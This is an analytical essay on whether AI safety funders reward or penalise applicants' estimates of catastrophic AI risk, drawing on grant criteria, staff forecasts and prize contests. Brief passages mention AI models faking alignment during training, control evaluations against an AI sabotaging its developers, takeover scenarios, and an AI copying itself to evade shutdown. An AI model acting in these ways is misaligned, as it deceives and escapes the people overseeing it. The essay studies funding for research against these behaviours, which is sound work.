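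This self-censorship could persist even if the funder did not prefer moderate claims. Muehlhauser says that most of the guesses he has heard about why Open Philanthropy declined something are wrong. An applicant who doesn't know why they were rejected may blame the interview about extinction and tell other applicants. A published policy of welcoming disagreement will not help much if applicants don't believe it.

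The wish to keep AI policy bipartisan may also favor moderate claims. Berger and Oehlsen think it is a mistake to pull safety into partisan frames, and they want to preserve support from both parties for "commonsense safety efforts". A group that needs both parties to listen may well choose the mildest claim that serves its purpose. But a conservative group whose leader puts the risk at 60% could serve this aim better than a progressive one whose leader puts it at 5%. A preference for bipartisanship should therefore lead funders to reject partisan groups whatever their risk estimates.

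The known political boundary fits that pattern. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser called work that engages conservatives especially urgent and said that other donors had millions of dollars for it, perhaps tens of millions, but that he had found few strong proposals. Habryka replied that Good Ventures' reluctance still discouraged people from working with the right. Neither was discussing anyone's probability of catastrophe. Berger and Oehlsen also say they value work that builds broad public awareness of AI's risks, which a funder that wanted to avoid alarm would be unlikely to do.

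The bipartisan argument for moderation also assumes that officials prefer it. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, says they often don't. He describes dinners where people worried about AI brought up terrorists using chatbots, and an elected official answered that he was more afraid of self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out and might exist within three years. Soares thinks softened messages sound dishonest, lead to policies that don't address superintelligence, and waste time that may be short. He has watched friends in policy present bioterrorism as the problem for years, but he doesn't say that funders asked them to. Officials who dine with Soares are probably more receptive than most. An adviser who briefs European policymakers estimated that about 88% of those he deals with had never had a conversation about AI's dangers, softened or not.

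### Taste or judgement

A funder might turn down a confident pessimist because the claim is embarrassing, or because it thinks the confidence is unjustified. The rejection would look the same to an outsider, but the two motives should lead to different decisions in other cases.

A funder that objects to overconfidence should object to it in both directions. Someone who puts the risk at 1% is as confident as someone who puts it at 99%, and both are more confident than someone who says 60%. So an objection to overconfidence is no reason to penalise a group merely for putting the risk above 50%. If a funder supports people who are sure that AI is safe but avoids both those who are sure that it isn't and those who say 60%, it probably prefers moderation. Muehlhauser's examples of funded sceptics don't settle this, because someone can doubt that a catastrophe is likely without being sure that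 AI is safe.

It would also help to know whether funders object to poorly supported risk estimates in private as well as in public. An estimate of 95% has the same support in a private memo as in a newspaper, so a funder that objects only to the newspaper version is protecting its reputation. A funder that cares about evidence should respond to a better argument for the same number, whereas one that cares about respectability should object less once eminent scientists start giving that number.

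The commentator Scott Alexander, defending careful language, says people often tell him that his writing made them take AI risk seriously after MIRI's had put them off. A funder that believed him could agree entirely with Yudkowsky and still fund someone else to explain his views.

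## The case that funders buy projects and people, not estimates

Suppose a small lab has a good plan for catching AI models that deceive their users, three people who have done this kind of work before, and a use for another $500,000. Some people think that a funder who already takes AI risk seriously will pay for this whether the lab's director puts the chance of catastrophe at 8% or 80%. On this view, the funder judges whether the plan could work, whether these people can carry it out, and whether they can spend the money well. The funder doesn't score the director's estimate and usually doesn't ask for it.

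Outsiders can check part of this, because funders publish their application forms and criteria.

### What applicants have to write

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months for technical work. It lists 21 research areas, which cover:

- attacks on AI models' safety training, and defences against them
- sophisticated misbehaviour, such as a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals during training
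- methods for looking inside a model to predict or change what it does
- theory that could tell people how far to trust a model without understanding all of it
- conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to superintelligence

Eight of the areas have a star, meaning the funder was especially eager to support them. Three have a dagger, meaning proposals in those areas faced a high bar.

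Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest. Open Philanthropy then invited the promising ones to send their research plans, organisational structure, timeline and budget. These materials and a short video call were usually enough for a small grant, but for larger grants staff wanted to discuss their biggest concerns with applicants. Open Philanthropy did not ask for a risk estimate in its published instructions, and it encouraged applications from researchers who had "barely thought about" the topics, many of whom wouldn't have such an estimate.

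The detailed criteria are technical too. One starred area is control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold if an AI were trying to sabotage its developers. According to Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP*, the guide to the research areas, a proposal needs realistic tasks that give a malicious model chances to do harm, a team that builds the safeguards, and a team that tries to beat them. Researchers can run that test equally well whether they expect sabotage or think it unlikely.

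Applicants' beliefs about the danger could come up in one place, since Open Philanthropy said it might ask them to connect their work to its own motivations, which were to keep AI agents of roughly human ability under control and to find methods that would still work on superintelligence. But applicants can do that by explaining what their project would achieve if the danger is real. Open Philanthropy itself called the reasons for expecting AI to develop harmful goals "plausible (but not conclusive)".

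Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance is more explicit about how staff chose. They judged applications as a whole, and the main considerations were:

- **Theory of change:** whether the project has a plausible way to make a catastrophe less likely or less severe
- **Track record:** past success with similar projects, or signs of promise
- **Strategic judgment:** good decisions under uncertainty, clear reasoning, and attention to the size of a problem
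- **Project risks:** whether the applicant knows what could go wrong and which risks matter most
- **Cost-effectiveness:** whether the budget is reasonable
- **Scale:** usually $200,000 to $2 million a year for a first grant

The probability of catastrophe isn't on this list either, though "strategic judgment" is broad enough to let it in.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) does ask applicants for probabilities. *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, an older version of its form, asks how confident applicants are that they will follow their spending plan, preferably with percentages. It also asks them to explain in one to three sentences how they will improve humanity's long-term prospects, what they would do with half the money, and which funders have turned them down, but it doesn't ask for an estimate of AI risk.

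In a longer attachment, applicants answer a question about their organisation's biggest contributions so far to reducing existential risk or otherwise improving humanity's prospects, with documents as evidence. Manifold Markets, which runs a prediction market, cited its grant programmes, its crowdfunding and an event called Manifest. The question reflects the entry threshold, but applicants get credit for what they have done.

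At the Long-Term Future Fund, the manager in charge of each application rated it from −5 to +5. Colleagues could add their own ratings, and the fund paid if the average passed a threshold. It approved 263 of 878 applications in the year to March 2023. The ratings covered the whole application, and applicants' quality and fit with the project counted heavily. In borderline cases, one of the fund's managers looked for dedication, a track record and exceptional talent, and worried about deceit or a habit of reckless solo action.

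Applicants can still exaggerate on these forms. In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, someone who had applied to both funds describes feeling "an urge to make things up" when a form asked how their project, nutrition tests for vegans, would affect the world. A former grantmaker at the philanthropy Arnold Ventures replied that such questions select for people who are good at bullshitting. But these questions tempt applicants to overstate what their project will achieve. AI safety funders already believe in the danger, so applicants gain more by exaggerating their project's impact than by exaggerating the danger.

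### What a grant changes

Berger's March 2026 letter explains why a funder might think this way. He writes that Coefficient Giving has historically tried to equalise marginal returns, meaning that an extra dollar should do about the same amount of good in any of its funds. If an extra dollar would do more good in one fund, Coefficient should move money there until the difference disappears. The difference eventually disappears because a sensible funder pays for the best opportunities first, leaving worse ones for later dollars.

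Here is a made-up example. A funder has $1 million left, and two groups want it for research on deceptive AI. One group already has $20 million and would use the extra money to hire a few people slightly sooner. The other has two excellent researchers and will close without the grant. Both groups are trying to prevent the same disaster, so its likelihood gives the funder no reason to prefer either. If the funder's staff doubled their own risk estimate, both grants would look more valuable, but the second group would still come first. (The comparison is harder when groups work on different dangers.)

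The Long-Term Future Fund published fictional but representative grants to illustrate what it would fund at different budgets. With only $100,000 for six months, it might have paid a highly recommended computer science graduate $55,000 to look for new ways that AI models fail. With $10 million, it might also have paid $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the managers didn't think was particularly impactful. In the summer of 2023 the fund was short of money and raised its funding threshold from 2.5 to 2.9. An application that scored 2.7 would have succeeded in the spring and failed in August, even if the applicant's opinion of AI hadn't changed.

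Berger now wants his staff to spend less time on marginal trade-offs, because nearly every fund has a bigger budget. A grantmaker on Coefficient's technical team likewise writes, in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, that the job isn't about the marginal grants. Berger says many of Coefficient's best grants were far above the funding bar, but only after staff had recruited a founder or helped to create an organisation. Others began as small bets, such as the $250,000 that Open Philanthropy gave in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The programme now runs several cohorts a year, each with around 100 fellows.

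This fits the idea that funders choose grants based on people. But it makes the application forms weaker evidence, because founders Coefficient seeks out may never fill one in.

### What holds funders back

If good teams are scarce, a funder loses out by rejecting one over its director's risk estimate. Funders' accounts suggest that good teams are scarce, although the main shortage has changed over time.

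In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund was limited mainly by money. In October 2024 applications to the governance call overwhelmed Open Philanthropy's staff, who began rejecting proposals they would previously have investigated. According to Berger, by early 2025 technical AI safety no longer lacked useful research directions but did lack funding and talent. His technical team made more than 200 grants that year.

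Since then, the complaints have mostly been about a shortage of people. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted by one of its staff in May 2026, estimates that a new AI grantmaker would probably move over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million. Founders are also in short supply, though a footnote in the same post points out that grantmakers with more time could search for them. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient's head of AI governance advertised for recruiters to find them, with a $5,000 reward for a successful referral. A former colleague calls the field "talent-starved" in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*. 80,000 Hours' career guide *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that the shortage of grantmakers could delay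 much of the new money by years.

Most of these statements come from people trying to recruit grantmakers, and Coefficient is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, so they have some reason to play up the shortage. The October 2024 decision is more convincing because Open Philanthropy turned away work it liked.

A shortage of talent makes it harder for funders to be picky about risk estimates, but a shortage of grantmakers encourages shortcuts, such as relying on a colleague's recommendation or a vague memory of an interview. A grantmaker with fifty applications to read by Friday might well treat a director's public prediction as a quick test of good sense.

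### How an estimate can get in unasked

The main objection is that a funder doesn't need to ask for a risk estimate to be influenced by it.

The choice of research areas is one way this could happen. The areas with daggers in the 2025 call were more transparent AI designs, conceptual work on the risks, and new "moonshots" for superintelligence. People who put the risk at 90% often do so because they expect current methods to fail on superintelligence, and they are the most likely to propose a moonshot. Someone at 10% may prefer to improve control evaluations, which had a star. The resulting grants could look as if Open Philanthropy had penalised pessimism, even if nobody there knew any applicant's estimate.

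Open Philanthropy said that its list was "biased toward" areas its evaluators knew and wasn't a ranking of importance. It was also far from confident that any existing technique would keep working on AI far beyond human ability, which is close to what many pessimists say. So the daggers may reflect how hard it is to judge speculative research. Still, the funder's view of the risk must affect which projects it seeks out. Coefficient's technical team assesses the importance, neglectedness and tractability of potential projects, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, and a more likely danger is more important.

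Judgments of an applicant's good sense are harder to defend against the objection, because an evaluator who finds an estimate of 95% or 0.1% overconfident could mark the applicant down on strategic judgment. Open Philanthropy told governance applicants that familiarity with its perspective would probably improve their chances, and its suggested reading included an essay arguing that the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to an AI takeover. But it also said it expected many strong applicants to disagree significantly with most of its AI staff. The Long-Term Future Fund said more candidly that its managers judged grants by their "subjective worldviews".

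Personal networks also matter. To be sure of consideration in SFF's 2026 round, an applicant needed an early "speculation grant" from someone chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Those people weigh Tallinn's priorities alongside their own reasoning. The recommenders who later score applications only have to skim each one. An applicant whose opinions seem strange to them could miss out on funding without anyone deciding to reject those opinions.

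A defender of the projects-and-people view can accept most of this and reply that these filters don't consistently favor higher or lower estimates. The daggers probably hurt pessimists, the reading list probably hurts sceptics, and SFF changes its recommenders every round. More importantly, many of the filters apply to the proposed work, which gives researchers a reason to change their projects but not to misstate their beliefs. A director who lowers a public estimate from 80% to 8% but submits the same moonshot still faces the high bar, while one who stays at 80% and proposes a control evaluation is applying in a favored area.

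The reply is convincing for the technical call, where staff could judge a fairly specific experiment. It is less convincing for advocacy groups and new organisations, because the funder relies on the leader's judgement and may see the estimate as evidence of that judgement.

Researchers could settle how much the risk estimate itself matters if they had scored applications, including rejected ones, along with the applicants' estimates. SFF's old form required applicants to let SFF publish their scores anonymously, but nobody can match an anonymous score to what a director has said in public. Applicants could also agree to publication under their own names, though those who did may not be typical. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* describes fictionalised versions of applications that narrowly succeeded or failed. The fund's list of promising applications it couldn't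 afford is also fictionalised, with each example based on one to three real applications. Fictionalising protects the applicants but removes the details a researcher would need.

An experiment would give clearer evidence. A funder could take old proposals, add a sentence giving the director's risk estimate as 5% or 60%, chosen at random, and show them to evaluators who hadn't seen them before. If evaluators approved 30% of the proposals with the low estimate, about the Long-Term Future Fund's usual rate, the funder would need roughly 350 proposals of each kind to have a good chance of detecting a rise to 40% among those with the high estimate. That fund received more than enough applications in a single year. The difficulty would be finding grantmakers with time to read the proposals.

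## What funders' own staff estimate, and which arguments they paid prizes for

AI safety funders have sometimes published their own estimates of the risk, and two of them offered prizes for arguments that would change those estimates. One collapsed before it could pay anybody. The other paid mostly sceptics, whereas you would expect a funder that wanted alarm to reward people who argued that the danger was greater than it thought.

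### Estimates from inside the funders

The most detailed estimate comes from Joe Carlsmith, then a research analyst at Open Philanthropy. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. In such a catastrophe, people permanently lose control of AI systems that seek power for themselves. He called the number "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

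In September 2022, the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropy attached to Bankman-Fried's exchange, published *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). It estimated that if somebody develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070, there is a 15% chance that loss of control will drive humanity extinct or drastically limit its future. AGI here meant, roughly, AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. In a footnote, Beckstead described the numbers as his own and not necessarily those of his team or its donors.

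Open Philanthropy (2023) asked nearly the same question in its own contest. The employees on the judging panel gave answers ranging from about 5% to about 50%.

| When | Who | Estimate | Outcome, date and condition | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Joe Carlsmith, Open Philanthropy | about 5% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | Left in October 2025 |
| 2021 | Four Open Philanthropy employees, in a survey | 6%, 35%, 50%, 50% | A drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intended; no date | Unnamed |
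| May 2022 | Carlsmith | over 10% | As in April 2021 | Left in October 2025 |
| September 2022 | Nick Beckstead, Future Fund | 15% | Extinction or a drastically limited future through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Resigned in 2022 |
| March 2023 | Open Philanthropy's contest panel | about 5% to 50% | Existential catastrophe through loss of control, if AGI arrives by 2070 | Anonymous |
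| July 2025 | Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy | roughly 50% that things go well | Even if people stay reckless; no date | Had already left, in 2024 |
| April 2026 | George Rosenfeld, Coefficient Giving | under 50% | The most catastrophic outcomes from AI; no date | Deputy director when he wrote |

Most of the people named here no longer work for a funder. Karnofsky left for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank (Berger, 2024, *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*), and later joined Anthropic. Carlsmith also joined Anthropic (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025). Ajeya Cotra, who is better known for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive than for estimating its dangers, led the technical AI safety programme in 2024 and now works at METR (METR, *Ajeya Cotra*). Tom Davidson, another long-serving AI strategist, also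 left in 2025. Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient Giving that rebuilding an AI research team was a potential priority for 2026. The older estimates are therefore a poor guide to what today's grantmakers believe, and they don't show what Tallinn or Buterin thinks.

Jason Schukraft, who worked at Open Philanthropy on choosing between causes, wrote that the organization had no "house view" on AI timelines or the probability of doom. He suggested that his team might survey senior staff from time to time to learn how their answers varied.

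Carlsmith's and Beckstead's estimates are closer than they look, because only Beckstead's assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. Carlsmith's 5% allows for a 35% chance that nobody can build the relevant kind of AI by then. If somebody can, his estimate rises to about 8% (0.051 ÷ 0.65). The same calculation raises his later estimate to more than 15%, about the same as Beckstead's, assuming he hadn't changed his mind about timing. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, instead converted Beckstead's 15% to 5.8% by allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive by 2070.

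The members of Open Philanthropy's panel all answered the same question, so wording can't explain the gap between their estimates. One member's estimate of the risk was ten times another's. Both worked for the funder, so an applicant who wanted to match its opinion of the risk would have had trouble finding out what that opinion was.

### What Coefficient's staff say now

Berger told Smith that the original case for funding AI safety rested on a low probability of a very big outcome. His colleague George Rosenfeld, deputy director for global catastrophic risks at Coefficient Giving, doesn't describe the probability as low. Rosenfeld wrote to his friends and family about AI in April 2026, and Coefficient later published the letter.

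In *A personal letter on transformative AI*, Rosenfeld (2026) thinks people will more likely than not avoid the most catastrophic outcomes. The outcomes he lists are AI takeover, an extreme concentration of power, and misuse on the scale of an engineered pandemic. "More likely than not" is consistent with a risk of either 5% or 45%, but he also calls the risks "frighteningly high". He recommends Yudkowsky and Soares's book but calls it over-confident, because he doesn't think a superintelligence would definitely kill everyone.

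Rosenfeld adds that a sensible world would be coordinating to "slow right down". Campaigners for a pause want much the same thing, and many put the risk far higher than he does. So when Coefficient turns down a group that wants to slow AI, its staff may share the group's main goal but disagree about the odds or about whether its campaign would work. The letter also shows that the funder was willing to publish an alarming message by a senior employee, though he wrote it carefully and warned readers that his views weren't mainstream.

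His estimate is probably not typical of everyone at Coefficient. Muehlhauser's inside view, for one, is higher.

### How the field's leaders compare

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%, and nine people (15%) said 70% or more.

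The question covered more than AI, and it included disempowerment as well as death. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought there was a significant chance of disempowerment. Even so, the answers overlap heavily with those of Open Philanthropy's panel three years earlier. A leader's estimate of 25% would have been in line with both groups, while an estimate of 70% would have been higher than any on the panel but similar to some at the summit.

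Critics questioned the organisers' choice of guests. One thought the guests represented about 30% of the thinking about AI safety. He said the organisers chose people partly for sharing a set of ideas, gave them memos by prominent believers in those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as the opinion of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the guests were a selected group but thought the memos had less influence than he suggested, because many people had probably answered the poll before reading them. Another critic said the organisers should be judged on whether they had invited the strongest opponents of the consensus, from groups such as MIRI, the campaign to pause AI and academic machine learning.

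This could have biased the median either way, since more guests from MIRI and the pause campaign would have raised it and more academics would probably have lowered it.

In the same survey, attendees rated where extra resources should go, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). They gave preventing takeover by misaligned AI −0.14, a slight lean towards spending less. Nearly all of that lean came from people who expected AGI later than 2032. The attendees most wanted extra resources for preventing people from using AI to seize power. A high estimate of the total risk evidently didn't mean that these leaders wanted more money for the danger that the most pessimistic groups emphasise.

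### The Future Fund offers to change its mind

The Future Fund's prize is the clearest offer by an AI safety funder to pay for a higher risk estimate, though it would pay just as much for a lower one. Beckstead and his colleagues wrote that "all of this AI stuff" might be a misguided sideshow or might deserve even more of their focus, and that they wanted to find out before spending hundreds of millions of dollars.

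To win one of the main prizes, an entrant had to publish an analysis that moved the fund's 15% estimate past a threshold:

| New estimate | Prize | Change in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | $500,000 | 2.3 times lower |
| 35% | $500,000 | 3.1 times higher |
| Below 3% | $1.5 million | at least 5.7 times lower |
| Above 75% | $1.5 million | at least 17 times higher |

The last column compares how persuasive the winners had to be. A 15% probability is the same as odds of 15 to 85. Under Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by how much more likely that evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. By this measure, a pessimist needed evidence about three times as strong as a sceptic did to win the same $1.5 million. The difference at the $500,000 level was small, and Beckstead may simply have picked round numbers.

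The fund offered similar prizes for changing its estimate of when AGI would arrive. Entrants who agreed with the fund could win $200,000 for writing the new standard reference on one of the questions, and a standard critique could earn the same. The fund also planned to have superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, check its judging. If they thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes after the fund had refused it, the entrant could still receive $200,000 or more.

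In a footnote, Beckstead accepted that the prize might encourage people to hold views unlike the fund's own. Some readers doubted that the prize could work for arguments that the risk was higher than the fund estimated. One said that prestigious philanthropy on this scale has an "inherent conservatism" and that a doom-laden outlook doesn't fit in. Another thought cultural biases might stop a pessimistic essay from winning even if its logic was sound.

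After FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that it was now very unlikely anyone would receive the prizes. He suggested that entrants send their work to Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy pays the sceptics

Open Philanthropy's replacement for the Future Fund's contest offered $225,000, a small fraction of what the Future Fund had promised. Judges gave a third of the marks for clarifying concepts and two-thirds for considerations that changed their beliefs, in either direction, about whether AGI would arrive by 2043 or how dangerous it would be. The panel included staff who worked on global health and staff who worked on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy kept their names secret so that entrants wouldn't tailor their entries to a particular judge's opinions.

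Out of 135 entries, the judges chose six, which Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed:

| Prize | Winner | Main argument |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution gives no evidence that AI's abilities will suddenly leap ahead of efforts to control it |
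| $37,500 | David Wheaton | By default, an AI has less than a 1% chance of learning to fake agreement with its developers' goals |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparable past events can supply a starting estimate for an AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | AI that learns by imitating people is probably safe |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Treating the uncertainty in forecasts differently gives a lower typical estimate |

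Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* also lists the payment. The choice of essays suggests that Open Philanthropy was not trying to pay for reasons for alarm.

The choice of winners drew comments on the announcement from people who were more worried about AI risk. Chris Leong said the winners seemed to suggest that Open Philanthropy was now less concerned, and asked by how much. Another commenter was "really quite upset" that the funder appeared to be treating the problem as less urgent just when it had become most urgent. The losing entries collected under *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* include one arguing that the probability of doom is high if AGI arrives, and another, by Greg Colbourn, about "a new era of acute risk".

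Schukraft replied that the winning essays hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". He said it wasn't surprising that the winners were more sceptical than the judges, because the judges had wanted the best challenges to the funder's view of AI. He had already warned readers that the judges didn't endorse every argument and that a different panel could reasonably have chosen other essays. He had also told them not to treat the winners as a guide to the research the funder preferred.

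His explanation is reasonable but incomplete. An essay arguing for 90% would also have challenged a panel whose answers ran from 5% to 50%, especially the judge at 5%, so something else must also explain why sceptical challenges did better. Perhaps more of the good entries were sceptical. But even if 80% of them were, judges with no preference would have picked six sceptical winners only about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). A very large majority of the good entries would have had to be sceptical for this to be the whole explanation.

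Another possible reason, which seems to me the most likely, is that the judges had already heard the case for high risk. Much of it was in Open Philanthropy's own reports, so an entrant who repeated it well would have changed few beliefs. If so, the contest rewarded arguments that were unfamiliar to the funder, and at the time most of those were sceptical.

Some commentators also criticized the judges' choice of arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz had written a rebuttal of the essay on financial markets but never thought to enter it, which he regretted when the original won. Zach Stein-Perlman thought that some of the winning essays were very weak evidence even if they were basically right, and worried that readers would defer to them because of Open Philanthropy's high status. Ted Sanders, who had entered an essay about timelines, was disappointed that five of the six prizes went to essays about safety.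 But he defended the essay on markets because investors have a strong financial incentive to be right.

The contest is good evidence that the largest funder would pay for arguments that it worried too much. It is weaker evidence that the funder preferred moderate claims, because an essay that puts the probability of a central danger below 1% isn't moderate. A prize for one essay is also very different from a grant that pays a team's salaries for three years.

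### Paying forecasters who disagreed

Open Philanthropy also announced a $75,000 prize alongside the contest for the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Schukraft called the tournament's results "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview".

The tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. They made forecasts, argued about them in teams, wrote up their reasons and revised their numbers. No one can check a forecast about 2100 for a long time, so the organisers used a substitute. They asked participants to predict what other participants would say and rewarded the ones who came closest. As Hadshar reports, the median estimates for AI were:

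| Outcome | By | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| | 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| | 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people | 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| | 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| | 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

These estimates are much lower than the funders', partly because they exclude futures in which people survive without control. They are also not conditional on AGI arriving. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrived by 2070, and the medians rose to 1% for superforecasters and 6% for AI experts. Even the experts' 6% is near the bottom of the range on Open Philanthropy's panel.

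The organisers also asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, and both gave AI the largest share. A donor could therefore agree with the superforecasters that AI has less than a 1% chance of causing extinction this century and still put AI first. This is strong evidence that people can support AI safety funding without a high estimate of the risk, though participants could choose only among existential risks and weren't spending their own money. In the final survey, when asked to divide $50 billion as if nobody had yet spent anything on these risks, the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second.

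The scoring may have held some estimates down. The people who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks themselves. Hadshar thinks this could mean they were more accurate in general, but the superforecasters were also a small social group who had often talked to one another. The background material quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's 10% and a similar figure from Carlsmith. One participant, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, thought others had treated these figures as the "doomer" position and hadn't wanted to go higher. If so, a published estimate from a funder's own analyst may also have kept others' estimates down.

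The superforecasters' record on AI has since become less impressive. Berger wrote in his letter for Coefficient Giving that AI had reached benchmarks much faster than most superforecasters or experts predicted, and that the experts had recently been more accurate than the superforecasters. This gives funders a defensible reason to put less weight on the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk, though it doesn't settle which group is right.

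In December 2022, two months after the tournament ended, Open Philanthropy recommended $6.3 million over three years for the institute's future research. It hadn't paid for the tournament. Open Philanthropy also paid $231,000 to Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, to review Carlsmith's report, a project the Future Fund had started before it collapsed.

Carlsmith had broken his estimate into six claims and given each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true. The superforecasters did the same:

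| Claim | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that plans and acts strategically at a high level, at a feasible cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a version that merely looks attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
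| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

(Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives about 0.2%. The 1% is their combined forecast for all six claims together.)

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three claims, thinking the AI more likely to arrive and harder to make safe, but they were far more confident that people would stop it before it took over. Carlsmith thinks the disagreement about the last claim is largely philosophical. In *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Carlsmith (2023) says the review made him somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning but didn't change his views much. The written arguments hadn't persuaded him, he wasn't sure how far to trust bare numbers about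 distant events, and he already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people who were concerned about AI, to try to find out why such disagreements last (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and some of its staff helped to find the most worried participants. The two groups read, forecast and argued for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours and the median concerned participant spent 31.

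The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention after the release of GPT-4, so some of even this small change did not come from the sceptics' arguments.

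The two groups could summarise each other's reasoning well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They agreed that AI would probably surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to become the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The concerned group put the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years at 40%, and the sceptics put it at 30%.

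The researchers also looked for a question that would settle the matter sooner. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair from about 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

Many of the sceptics still took the risk seriously. "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk," one of them said. Another saw no reason for the policy response to differ between a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing most of humanity. A funder who agreed would have little use for a grantee's higher estimate, because they would already be doing everything it could justify.

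### Could a grantee gain by going higher?

Carlsmith's response to the superforecasters suggests that a grantmaker who puts the risk at 20% would change that estimate very little just because an applicant said 60%. The superforecasters had proven records and no grant to win, yet they persuaded him only somewhat. An applicant asking for money would presumably persuade him less. By 2023 any grantmaker also knew that some people in the field considered catastrophe nearly certain, so another high estimate would have added little information.

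If the grantmaker gave the applicant's number a tenth of the weight, its estimate would rise from 20% to 24%, which would make rival proposals look better too.

A commenter on the Future Fund's prize pointed out that moving a funder's risk estimate from 15% to 1.5% would be very hard. A tenfold change in the funder's estimate of the cost of solving the problem seemed much easier to achieve, and would affect the value of a grant by about as much. This gives grantees another reason to oversell the project rather than the danger.

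A higher estimate could even hurt an applicant if the grantmaker agrees with Rosenfeld that near-certainty is over-confident. By definition, the leaders of pessimistic organisations put the risk above the top of the 2023 panel's range, although they usually attach a different condition to their estimates. That panel would have had little reason to object to an estimate of 30%, but an applicant who estimated 95% would have had to explain why every judge was wrong.

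The explanation for an estimate might still attract funding. If a grantmaker accepted an applicant's new argument for a 60% risk estimate, that could change how much the funder spent and which projects looked promising, and the applicant would be well placed to run those projects. The Future Fund promised to pay for this kind of persuasion, and two-thirds of the marks in Open Philanthropy's contest were for changing a judge's beliefs.

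A change of opinion among many trusted people would probably influence a funder more than one applicant's essay. Rosenberg and colleagues found that, for both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds about the risk. A funder whose staff think the same way could become more alarmed if all their peers did, though any resulting increase in its budget would help every grantee.

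Sceptics had more visible success in 2023, but the contest prizes were one-off payments of at most $50,000. The Forecasting Research Institute received $6.3 million for measuring what other people believed. Presumably it could have received that money whichever way the superforecasters had answered.

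## Funding of the most pessimistic organisations

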